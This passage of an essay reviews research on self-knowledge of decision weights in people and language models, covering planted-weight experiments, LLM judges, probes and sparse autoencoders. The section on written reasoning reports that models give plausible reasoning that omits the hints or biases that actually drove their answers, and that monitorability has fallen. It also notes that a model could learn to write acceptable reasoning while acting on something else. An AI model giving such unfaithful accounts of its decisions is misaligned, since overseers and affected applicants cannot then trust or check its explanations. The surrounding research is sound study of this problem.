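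The beginners did not become experts in a minute. The pictures came from a study of unusual types, which were much harder to sex than the average chick, and a professional with a live bird can press the bump to see its shape more clearly. The beginners never had to hold a chick. Hatcheries also demand more accuracy than a simple rule provides. One hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything. The professionals estimated they had reached 95% accuracy within a few months, but several said they needed years to learn all the rare types.

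Still, the study weakens the inference that if experts cannot explain a judgment, nobody can. For this task, part of the knowledge was tacit only because nobody had asked the right questions. Carlson could point to the right place and recognise the right description, and some sexers already called males "round" and females "pointy". None of the professionals interviewed recalled seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results. An outsider who knew about visual perception turned the sexers' scattered remarks into a usable rule.

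### Do people know what moves their choices?

The MYCIN group recognised that rules can work without describing how the expert thinks. Comparing the weights people report with the weights fitted to their judgments tests self-knowledge more directly. Psychologists have long made this comparison, and for much of that time the prevailing view of people's self-knowledge was pessimistic.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper is the best-known statement of the view that people are largely unaware of the factors and mental operations behind most of their choices. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked to explain a choice work out a plausible answer afterwards, much as an outsider would (summarised in Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*).

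Even a correct explanation of one's own judgment may come from general knowledge. A loan officer who says that debt counted against an applicant could be right simply because debt usually counts against applicants, and someone who has never met her could say the same. To show that she has special access to her own thinking, researchers have to show that she explains her decisions more accurately than an informed observer does.

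Nisbett and Wilson's view became very influential. For example, it encouraged policymakers to change the setting in which people choose instead of helping them understand their own decisions. Clinical psychologists, however, still assumed that patients can become aware of what drives their bad decisions, and many effective therapies depend on this. In other experiments, people were often more confident in their choices when the choices were better, which would be surprising if they had no access to how they made them.

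Morris and colleagues also criticise the experiments of the 1970s and 1980s that compared reported weights with fitted ones. Most used small groups of undergraduates, and the choices had no consequences. The researchers also assumed that everyone combines all the factors in a weighted sum, when people often take shortcuts. Someone who takes a shortcut and describes it honestly can look mistaken if the researcher has fitted the wrong kind of formula.

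Suppose a loan officer checks past defaults, then jobs, then home ownership, and reports that a clean record is overwhelmingly important. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 fit her choices as well as weights of 4, 2 and 1 do, but her report seems accurate under the first set and exaggerated under the second.

### Family doctors and their prescriptions

In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (1995), Clare Harries asked British family doctors how likely they would be to prescribe drugs, such as those that lower cholesterol or prevent migraine, to a series of hypothetical patients. Each patient's description contained 12 or 13 pieces of information. Harries fitted a separate formula to each doctor's answers and asked the doctors afterwards how important each piece of information had been.

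On average, only about four of the factors detectably influenced a doctor's prescribing decisions. The reported weights agreed moderately well with the fitted weights, but the doctors tended to overrate the importance of certain factors. The reported weights also varied less from doctor to doctor than the fitted weights did.

Perhaps the doctors knew their own policies but could not express them as numbers. Recognising a policy is easier than stating one, and in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), Reilly and Doherty examined whether people can recognise their own. Harries and others tested this with 32 family doctors in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000). Each doctor tried to pick out her own policy from a set that included her colleagues' policies. Some of the policies came from what doctors had said and some from the formulas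 fitted to their decisions.

The doctors were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had derived statistically. If they had known their true weights but been unable to state them, they should have recognised the derived policies more easily. They did not, and Harries rejected that explanation in her thesis. But equal scores alone do not prove that the doctors had poor self-knowledge, since a doctor whose two policies were similar would recognise both equally well.

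A second experiment suggests that the reports were based on which information people looked at. Thirty doctors had to select each piece of information before they could see it, so the researchers could record what they looked at. The pattern of selection was similar to the doctors' ratings of importance and unlike the fitted weights.

A doctor might check whether each patient smokes, then prescribe much the same treatment either way. She would remember checking and could reasonably say that smoking was important, although its fitted weight would be close to zero. Harries and others conclude that the doctors may know how much they attend to each piece of information. This is knowledge of their own behaviour, but it is different from knowing what would have changed their decisions.

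Harries's thesis also supports the view that the reports have a second source, the doctors' ideal of how a good doctor should decide. This ideal could guide both what doctors look up and what they say afterwards. It would also help explain why their stated policies were so alike, since they presumably learned similar ideals.

### Morris and colleagues' experiments

Morris and colleagues designed their experiments to avoid the faults of the earlier ones. They analysed data from 1,144 people in five studies, with samples that matched the American population in age, race and gender. In the three choice studies, 723 people each made 100 choices between two options. A table described the options by nine factors, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. People had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they chose, but not that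 they would have to report it later.

Two of the studies used imaginary rental homes. In one, everyone faced the same 100 choices, and in the other, each person had a different set. The third used real films, described by qualities such as plot and dialogue, and at the end people had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

Afterwards people rated how much they had cared about each factor, on a scale from not at all to completely decisive. They also read descriptions of three common shortcuts and said how far each matched what they had done:

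- Choosing on a single factor and ignoring the rest.
- Giving equal weight to every factor they considered.
- Noting only which option was better on a factor, and not by how much. If one home has 2,000 square feet and the other 1,600, the first simply wins on size.

The researchers then looked for the weights and the combination of shortcuts that best fitted each person's choices. Only 40% of people used the full weighted sum that earlier research had attributed to everyone.

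The table shows the correlation between each person's reported and fitted weights across the nine factors, averaged over people. It also shows the share of people who correctly reported whether they had used each of the three shortcuts. About 17% would have been right by guessing.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reported with fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
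| The same, without people who used a single factor | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, using only each person's three weightiest factors | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Reported all three shortcuts correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People who based their choices on a single factor could get a correlation of 1 by naming it. They made up around half of the sample in the studies of homes and 15% in the study of films. Excluding them lowers the averages only slightly, so they do not explain the result. Knowing which factors they ignored is also not the only reason people score well. When the researchers looked only at the three factors that counted most for each person, the correlations stayed high for homes but were modest for films.

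People were less reliable about their method than about how much each factor mattered. Roughly half to two thirds of them got at least one of the three shortcuts wrong. So a person can know fairly well that location mattered twice as much as size without knowing how she combined the two to make a choice.

Accuracy also varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Neither reasoning ability, nor experience with renting homes or choosing films, nor people's own ratings of how introspective they were reliably predicted it. A listener therefore cannot tell from how self-aware someone seems whether her account of a decision is accurate.

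### People compared with observers

The studies with observers address Nisbett and Wilson's argument directly. Each of 421 new participants saw all the choices one earlier participant had made and tried to report that person's weights and shortcuts. The researchers paid the observers, but not the original participants, for accuracy.

The people who had made the choices still did better than the observers, with average correlations higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. That puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. The original participants were also somewhat more likely to report the shortcuts correctly. The observers had seen the same choices and shared the same general knowledge, so the original participants must have had another source of information.

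Introspection is the obvious explanation for why people explain their own choices more accurately than observers do, but people may also know things about themselves that observers don't, such as that they have always hated small homes. Morris and colleagues think such self-knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of these choices were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the other person in age, race and similar respects. They acknowledge that neither result rules it out, and suggest changing people's choices with a subtle visual cue that nobody would expect to matter, then checking whether people can report its effect.

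The observers' correlation of 0.63 for homes shows that a paid stranger can learn a good deal about someone's weights by reading 100 of her choices. Judgment analysis also infers weights from choices, but with a computer.

Morris and colleagues described the experiments with homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. The actual figures were 0.80 and 0.86. Only three of the scientists predicted 0.80 or higher, and senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. Their average prediction for the reporting of shortcuts, 36%, was almost exactly right.

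### Why the results differ

The older experiments fitted one kind of formula to everyone, which probably made people look less self-aware than they were. This does not obviously explain Harries's results. She reanalysed some of her data to check whether linear modelling had produced the gap between what doctors said and what they did, and concluded that it had not. However, she did not fit the same range of shortcuts as Morris and colleagues.

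A more promising explanation is that professional judgment has an outside standard to meet, while taste does not. Someone choosing a home can care about the kitchen as much as she likes, but a doctor has learned which facts ought to influence a prescription. When asked what influenced her, the doctor may report what she was taught instead of how she decided, especially if she did look at all the facts she was taught to consider. The similarity of the doctors' stated policies fits this explanation well. If it is right, training could make experts' reports more plausible but less faithful, because it gives them a ready-made answer.

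It also matters whether people receive the factors in a list or have to perceive them. Morris and colleagues expect people to be less aware of a factor's influence when nobody has labelled the factor for them. A table with a row for "size" practically gives people the word to use in their later report. This cannot explain the difference between the doctors and the home-seekers, since both worked from written descriptions. But it does distinguish both groups from chick sexers, and from judges who may react to how well groomed a defendant looks.

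The task may also have made self-knowledge easier. Making a hundred quick, low-stakes choices with nine factors each encourages people to settle on a simple strategy, which is easier to describe. But people who used several factors also reported them well, and repetition can turn a deliberate choice into a habit that people no longer notice.

The researchers' formulas also assume that each person kept the same weights throughout and that the factors did not interact. Morris and colleagues found no strong violations of either assumption. Both are doubtful in medicine, as Hammond's work on clinicians and Clancey's objection to Yu's rules suggest. If a doctor's weights change from patient to patient, the doctor has no single set of weights to report.

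Researchers have since run versions of the comparison on language models, but Morris and colleagues did not test professionals at work. The decision scientists in their study made predictions about other people and did not report on their own choices. A proper test of loan officers or doctors would fit several kinds of rule to each person's judgments in their own field, then compare that person's report with reports from colleagues who had seen the same cases. Because colleagues share the same training, a doctor who merely recited what she had learned would do no better than they did.

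It would also have to include factors that nobody wrote in the file. Morris and colleagues point out that people making choices about others may prefer not to know their own biases, or may know them and not want to say. A loan officer, for example, has much more reason to hide the weight she gave to an applicant's accent than the weight she gave to debt.

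## Whether language models can report their own weights

Morris and colleagues had to estimate people's weights from their choices, since nobody can look up a person's true weights. With a language model, researchers can pick the weights themselves, train the model to choose by them, and then prompt it to report them. They can also delete one factor from a case and run the model again, which they can't do with a loan officer who has already read the file.

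These experiments show that a model can sometimes report its weights about as accurately as people report theirs. But this ability depends on the model and on details of its training, and a model whose choices follow its weights closely may still report them inaccurately.

### Planting weights in GPT-4o

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted weights in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They made up 100 agents, each of which always chose between two items of the same type. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. The two items differed on five factors, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. The researchers gave each of an agent's five factors a random weight between −100 and +100, and the agent always preferred the item with the higher weighted sum.

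A model can't guess random weights from what most people like. Suppose Macbeth's weight is −80 on ceiling height and +40 on floor area, and each factor runs from 0 for the lowest value available to 1 for the highest. The largest condo with the highest ceilings scores −80 + 40 = −40, while the smallest with the lowest ceilings scores 0. Macbeth therefore chooses the small one, although most people would prefer the large one.

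The researchers trained both models on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all. The examples showed the options and the agent's choice, but never the weights. The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each agent and fitted weights to those choices using logistic regression, a method for modeling choices between two options. Finally, they showed the models ten more pairs of options per agent and asked for five weights from −100 to 100 instead of a choice. They asked every question in a new conversation, so the models could not work out their weights by rereading their choices.

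| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and fitted weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Fitted weights and the original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fitted weights and the trained model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Fitted weights and the trained model's reports, after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models learned to choose much as the agents did, and their reports were moderately accurate. The reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the fitted weights, so they account for about 29% of the variation in those weights. Before this training, the models did little better than chance on the same questions, so common sense does not explain the result.

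Comparing the trained models with the original models is a weaker test than the one Morris and colleagues used, because the original models had read none of the choices, while Morris's observers had read all the choices of the person they were describing. Anyone with the 5,000 choices and a regression program could have recovered the weights quite well. The experiment therefore shows that training on choices gave the models information they could report, but not that they reported it better than an informed observer would.

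The models' reports became more accurate with practice. The researchers trained the models on correct reports for 50 of the agents and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. Because the weights were random, one agent's weights could not be predicted from another's, so the models cannot have learned the test answers during training.

A third experiment used weights that nobody had planted. The models chose for 100 new agents, relying on their existing assumptions about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Practice with the original agents raised the correlation between reported and fitted weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging because most of the weights people want to know about in real systems were not planted. However, common sense could again explain the result. A model might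 assume that Valjean cares about price and use that assumption both to choose and to report. The researchers did not check whether a different model could have guessed the weights equally well.

Plunkett and colleagues point out that the models' figures after practice are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people choosing homes. But the people had no practice, so it is fairer to compare them with the models before practice, whose figures of 0.54 and 0.50 are slightly below even the 0.57 for people choosing films. The models' figures also pool 500 weights from 100 agents, whereas the human figures are averages of each person's own correlation.

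### Repeats on newer models

Nobody appears to have published the same test on the largest commercial models of 2026. The closest is a repeat on smaller models with public parameters. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) planted weights for 100 characters in five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters.

All five versions learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between planted and fitted weights. Only the largest showed signs of learning to report the planted weights. In the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reported weights ended up negatively correlated with the planted ones. The researchers have only a speculative explanation for this.

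During training, the largest version's reports got worse before they got better. Before training, its reports agreed moderately well with its choices, probably because both followed common sense. Training then changed the choices before it changed the reports. In one run, after 1,000 training steps, the fitted weights correlated at 0.82 with the planted ones, but the reports correlated at only 0.25 with the fitted weights. By step 3,000 these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training included no reports. Anyone who had tested the model only at step 1,000 would have concluded that it could not describe its own choices.

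Results for Gemma-4, a family of models from Google, were less consistent. The researchers tried 15 training set-ups on two sizes of model. Some runs of the 31-billion-parameter version produced both accurate choices and accurate reports. In the other runs with accurate choices, the correlation between reports and fitted weights was 0.3 or lower. A bank that trained such a model on its own past decisions could not tell from the quality of the model's new decisions whether its explanations of them were accurate.

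Atkinson and colleagues suspect that how accurately a model reports its learned preferences depends on where in the network they are stored. When training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, the model's reports became much more accurate than when training could change every layer. Changing only the later layers did not help. They tentatively suggest that the network already has some mechanism for putting information into words, and that this mechanism can use only information stored in early enough layers.

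They also measured how far choosing and reporting relied on the same trained components. The measure, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones. Scores varied too much between models to show whether any one model was reliable. Some models reported accurately despite a low score, and the researchers suggest that these may be "correct confabulators", which give the right answer through a process unconnected with how they choose.

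### Accurate reports without introspection

Plunkett and colleagues called their reporting questions "introspection prompts", but they say they do not know whether the models introspected. Training a model to make the choices Macbeth would make might also have taught it to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly, without anything like introspection. Morris and colleagues could not rule out something similar in people.

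Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that the experiment had strong controls against guessing from the question. They set a stricter standard for introspection. The report must depend on something inside the model that nobody could work out from the input, and the model must represent its own internal states as such. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal total passed a threshold would be reliable, but it would not be monitoring itself in any interesting sense. In their experiments on other supposed cases of introspection, simple classifiers given only the input often predicted the correct answers as well as the models did.

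*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more favourable view. It cites an experiment in which researchers made a model take more risks by adding one fixed pattern to its internal activity. The model could then describe itself as risk-seeking. The paper concludes that such self-descriptions come at least partly from an introspective mechanism.

An accurate report is useful to a loan applicant whatever produced it. How the model produced it matters more to the bank, because a stored description can go out of date. At step 1,000 in the Qwen3 experiment, training had changed the model's choices, but its reports did not yet match them. The same could happen whenever a developer updates a model.

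A report could also be accurate but too vague to use. *The Quine Test* (2026) had ten models describe themselves in 100 to 2,000 words, then gave each description to another model to see whether it would answer 110 forced-choice questions the same way. On average, the descriptions brought the second model no closer to the first than a generic prompt did. The gain was probably below 0.01, compared with 0.097 when the text listed the first model's answers. Descriptions that the researchers derived from a model's recorded choices did no better, so the models may not have lacked self-knowledge, and the problem may be that prose conveys preferences poorly.

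### Naming the factor that mattered most

An applicant is more likely to ask for the main reason than for five numbers. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether models can name that reason. They studied the weights that the models already had, without planting any. Each problem offered two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software, which the researchers rated low, medium or high on four factors. For example, the drugs differed in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on all four factors. The models had to choose one and name the most important factor in their choice.

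The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without written reasoning before the answer. For each model and topic, they fitted a logistic regression to 4,800 choices, then used it to predict choices in new problems. A factor's contribution to a choice is its fitted weight times the difference between the two options on that factor. They treated the factor that contributed most to the option the regression predicted as the language model's main reason.

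This factor need not have the largest weight. Suppose that efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety a weight of 0.9. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and the two are otherwise equal. Efficacy contributes 1.2 in favour of A and safety 1.8 in favour of B, so the regression predicts B, with safety as the main reason.

The regression predicted 80.4% of the new choices. Giving every factor the same weight predicted 69.2%, so the models did weight some factors more than others. In only 61.0% of cases, the factor that the model named matched the one the regression identified. Agreement ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano on software without written reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini on policy with written reasoning.

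The gap between 80.4% of choices predicted and 61.0% of reasons matched is smaller than it looks. A random guess would predict half the choices but name the right factor, out of four, only a quarter of the time. The 61.0% also includes cases in which the regression predicted the wrong option, so the model's reason for the option it chose would not match a reason for the other one. If every match came from a correctly predicted choice, the match rate among those choices would be 0.610/0.804, or about 76%.

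Near-ties between factors explain some of the remaining mismatches. The researchers sorted the choices by the gap between the top two factors, this time using the option the model had actually chosen. The named factor differed from the fitted one 42.0% of the time in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11.0% of the time in the quarter with the largest. Naming the second factor is hardly a mistake when the two count almost equally, but the 11.0% error rate is harder to excuse because one factor clearly dominated those choices.

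In two versions of the drug problems, the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named the irrelevant factor in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, while the regression picked it in 1.1% to 1.6%. The models' reasons were therefore nearly always sensible, which makes it hard for a reader to notice when they are wrong.

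Freedman and Toni tested whether the named factor or the fitted one had more influence by removing each in turn from the description in 314 cases where the two differed. Removing the fitted factor changed the choice in 186 cases (59%), and removing the named factor changed it in 113 (36%). Setting both options to "medium" on the fitted or named factor changed the choice in 187 and 96 cases, respectively. Some choices would have changed anyway because the models' answers vary from run to run, but that does not explain why altering the fitted factor changed more of them. These results are the study's best evidence that the models' stated reasons were sometimes wrong, because they come from changing the input and not from the regression alone.

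### A court's weights and a bank's

Organisations that use a language model may want it to weigh factors as they do. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, applied the lens model's method of comparing two sets of fitted weights to 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. They had a language model code each case for 45 yes/no factors, such as delay or problems with access to a lawyer. Ten models then decided the same cases from the coded profiles. The researchers fitted one set of weights to the court's decisions and one to each model's, and compared them by cosine similarity:

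similarity = Σ cᵢmᵢ / (√Σcᵢ² × √Σmᵢ²)

Here cᵢ is the court's weight on factor i and mᵢ is the model's. The result is 1 if the model's weights are in the same proportions as the court's, 0 if the two sets are unrelated, and −1 if the proportions are the same but every sign is reversed. With two factors, if the court's weights are 4 and 2, a model with weights of 2 and 1 scores 1, and a model with weights of 1 and −2 scores 0.

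The ten models' similarity scores ranged from −0.211 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.844 for GPT-5.4-mini, which is from the same OpenAI family. Neither price nor performance on general benchmarks predicted the score. When the researchers described the court's weights in the prompt, GPT-5.4-nano's score rose by 0.906, to about 0.70. They also told the models how their weights differed from the court's and asked them to correct themselves. This raised the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, by 0.755, but lowered that of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast by 0.346. A model may be unable to adjust its weights even when given an accurate description of them.

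The second part of the study used old German consumer credit records in which a bank had rated applicants as good or bad risks. The bank's fitted weights included some on sex, marital status and whether the applicant was a foreign worker. Five models rated the same applicants and labelled how important the factors were in each case. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status "HIGH" in 56.8% of cases.

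The fitted weights differ from Claude's labels, but how much depends on the instructions it had received. When Claude had no guidance, foreign-worker status had a relative weight of 0.15 in its decisions, close to the 0.13 in the bank's own and not far below the 0.17 that the bank gave to length of employment. A label of "HIGH" would not be badly wrong in that case. After the researchers described the bank's policy in the prompt, the relative weight of foreign-worker status in Claude's decisions fell to 0.03, which would make the same label very misleading. Weller and Barkett treat the labels as evidence that stated and actual weights differ, but they do not say which instructions Claude had when it produced them.

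Here the model's statement made its decisions look more discriminatory than the fitted weights suggest. An auditor would usually worry about the reverse, but labels from that condition alone would still have misled an auditor about decisions made under the bank's policy.

### Judges that agree on the factors but not on the verdict

Developers often use language models to judge which of two answers to a question is better. The overall verdict depends on how the model compares the answers on each factor and how much weight it gives that factor. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately, using 21 models as judges on 50,013 pairs of answers. Each model gave an overall verdict and, in separate questions, judged which answer had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, correctness and detail.

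Judges that preferred different answers still agreed on 85.9% of these separate comparisons. This figure excludes two judges that were strongly swayed by the order of the answers. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent answers found the first more insightful, but the judges disagreed about which advantage mattered more.

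Agreement was below average on some of the qualities that matter most. When judges preferred different answers, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on whether the final answer was correct 66.0% of the time, so part of their disagreement was about the qualities themselves. But even when two judges had both clearly assessed at least 20 qualities and agreed on all of them, they still preferred different answers 14.5% of the time.

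Cao and colleagues also fitted weights to each judge's verdicts. Each judge's weights were very stable, with a reliability of 0.91 or more between two halves of the data, but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. Like clinicians and loan officers, models therefore have measurable priorities that differ from one to another.

The judges in the study were not asked to report their weights, but the study shows how a true statement can fail to explain a verdict. A judge that prefers the second workout plan "because it is more specific" is right that the plan is more specific, but judges that preferred the first plan would have agreed. The statement does not show how much specificity counted, or why insight counted for less.

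Stating the criteria in the prompt gave only loose control over the weights. In a smaller experiment, listing six criteria made all four judges agree more often with the verdicts the researchers wanted, but one judge's fitted weights moved further from those that would best reproduce the verdicts. The researchers had more success when they left the models unchanged and combined the judges' separate comparisons using weights fitted to examples of the desired verdicts. This raised average agreement across all 21 judges from 66.5% to 72.0%.

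### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out what tipped the balance.

In one experiment from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on some sets of questions.

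The models in that study were early ones that wrote reasoning only when prompted to. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic later tested models trained to reason at length (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

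A loan file might contain a note that a previous officer recommended approval. The model writes several accurate paragraphs about income, savings and debt, then approves the loan. If it refuses the same file without the note, the note made the difference, but even a careful reader of those paragraphs could not have known that. The problem does not seem to be disappearing as models improve. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability, meaning how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning what it is doing, had fallen in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

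Turpin, Chen and their colleagues tested whether models mention an influence unprompted, whereas Plunkett and colleagues, in the experiments with planted weights, asked directly about every factor. A model might leave the officer's note out of its reasoning and still give it a high weight when asked. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that training models to report their weights might also make their written reasoning more faithful. Developers are wary of training the reasoning text directly, because a model could learn to write acceptable reasoning while still acting on something else.

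Written reasoning can nevertheless make a model's reports more accurate. Freedman and Toni found that GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B named the fitted factor more often with reasoning than without it on all three topics. Ministral-3-14B named it less often with reasoning on all three, but its reasoning and non-reasoning versions were trained separately, and the regression also predicted the reasoning version's choices less well. In a single run by Atkinson and colleagues, the largest Qwen3 model's reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training when it could reason before answering.

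### When the fitted weights are wrong

A mismatch between reported and fitted weights can mean that the report, the fitted weights, or both are wrong. Weller and Barkett call their fitted weights the "behavioral ground truth", which claims too much, because they acknowledge that the weights omit any factor nobody coded and any interaction among factors. The court's judges read full case files and never saw the 45 yes/no factors. Cao and colleagues state more carefully that their weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. Hoffman gave the same warning about clinicians when he called such formulas paramorphic.

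Fitted weights also contain random error, because researchers estimate them from a limited number of choices. Even a perfect report would therefore have a correlation below 1 with them. Planted weights provide a partial check, because researchers know the rule that generated the training examples. But a network trained on those examples may learn to imitate a weighted sum without computing one.

Freedman and Toni tested how much their conclusions depended on the formula by comparing the original regression with two alternatives. One was a regression in which a two-level difference did not have to count twice as much as a one-level difference. The other was a table that could give each combination of differences its own prediction. The main factor in the table differed from the one in the original regression in about 7% of cases, so some of the models' apparent errors depend on the choice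 of formula. The overall match between the factors the models named and the fitted factors stayed at 60% to 61% with all three.

The table could in principle have captured interactions between factors, but it predicted 80.6% of choices, hardly more than the regression's 80.4%. This suggests that the models' preferences in these problems were close to additive and that much of the misfit came from inconsistent choices. The evidence is not strong, because the table used an additive formula for combinations that never appeared in the training problems. The problems were also artificial, with four factors on a three-level scale. In a real loan file, there are far more ways for one fact to change the meaning of another.

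The report formats gave models no way to describe such interactions, even if they could. Plunkett and colleagues' models had to answer with five numbers, Freedman and Toni's with the name of one factor, and Weller and Barkett's with labels such as "HIGH". Suppose a model counts debt against applicants only when their savings are low. Its most faithful report would state that rule. In these experiments, the model would have had to give debt a single number or label, which the researchers would have compared with a fitted weight that averages over applicants with high and low savings.

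## What is found inside neural networks

Researchers who have a network's parameters do not have to rely on the model's own account of its weights. They can write out every multiplication and addition between the loan file and the word "approve", and the last step is usually a weighted sum:

score = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here h is the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce for this input, one per unit, and w is a fixed list of parameters. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes this step for language models, which have a separate w for every token in their vocabulary. Subtracting the w for "refuse" from the w for "approve" gives a single formula whose score is positive whenever "approve" is more probable.

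Suppose that h has only two entries, that w is (0.4, 0.3), and that an applicant's file produces h = (0.5, −0.87). The contributions are 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and 0.3 × −0.87 = −0.26, so the score is −0.06 and the model rejects the application. These contributions are as exact and faithful as those in the loan table, but they belong to "unit 1" and "unit 2", not to income and debt. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model from 2024, h would have 2,304 entries.

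### More concepts than units

The units are hard to name because each one usually responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern across many units. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as:

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

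Each f is the pattern for one concept, each a is how strongly that concept is present, and m is much larger than the number of units. For any input, most of the a's are zero. A pattern that corresponds to something recognisable is called an internal feature.

Two units could hold three concepts like this:

| Concept | Pattern across the two units | Effect on the score (w·f) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | (1, 0) | +0.40 |
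| Home ownership | (−0.5, 0.87) | +0.06 |
| Past default | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.46 |

The patterns for a steady job and a past default add up to (0.5, −0.87), which is the applicant's h. The model therefore refused her because the past default (−0.46) outweighed the steady job (+0.40). The total is still −0.06, but each contribution now corresponds to a named concept. The activity of the first unit alone doesn't explain the refusal, because a steady job raises it and both of the other concepts lower it.

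This arrangement works only if few concepts are present at once, because an applicant with all three characteristics would produce (0, 0), the same as an applicant with none.

If researchers knew all the patterns, they could rewrite the last step of a network as an additive formula with named factors. That formula would still not show why the network treated the factor "past default" as present. Earlier layers compute this, and they contain many interactions. Language models also have attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and what they move depends on the text.

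### Probes

The simplest way to look for a concept is a probe, which is a small formula that predicts a named property from a network's internal activity. A researcher collects the activity for several thousand loan files, labels each file by whether it mentions a past default, and fits the weights u and the constant b in:

probability of a past default = 1 / (1 + e^−(u·h + b))

If the formula works on new files, the information is present in the network at that point. The remaining error is the share of files the formula misclassifies. But a probe doesn't reproduce any of the network's behaviour, and it cannot show that the network uses the information. A network that reads applications could carry traces of an applicant's postcode through many layers without the postcode affecting any decision. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activity along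 the pattern u and see whether the output changes. Probes also find only the concepts that somebody thought to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for internal features without a list of concepts. It is a second network that takes the activity x from one layer, converts it into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds the original from that list:

z = f(Wx + b), and x̂ = Dz + d

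Training adjusts W, b, D and d to make the rebuilt activity x̂ as close as possible to x while keeping z sparse. Each column of D is then a candidate for one of the patterns in the superposition formula. To name the pattern, people or another language model read the texts in which it is most active and look for what those texts have in common.

The autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 candidate features, with about 160 active at a time in one typical setting. One of these autoencoders accounted for 85% of the variation in the layer's activity. The remaining 15% could still matter a great deal to the output, so an autoencoder that reproduces most of a layer's activity may not reproduce the network's decisions.

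An autoencoder can reconstruct its input closely and still miss most of the true features, as the same researchers showed with artificial data. They created lists of 100 numbers, each a mix of about 20 patterns from a known set of 3,200, and made some patterns much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true patterns, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An analyst using an autoencoder on a lender's model might miss the rare circumstances that make a case unusual.

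Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders whose patterns had to stay close to random starting values. On real language models, these did almost as well as normal ones:

| Test | Normal autoencoder | Patterns kept near random values |
|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well short descriptions predict when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of probes that use one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
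| Changing one fact in the output without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the "close to random" patterns could each still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. When the researchers fixed the patterns completely, the share of variation accounted for fell to 0.58 and the score for changing single facts fell to about 0.6. They describe their results as a criticism of the tests and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

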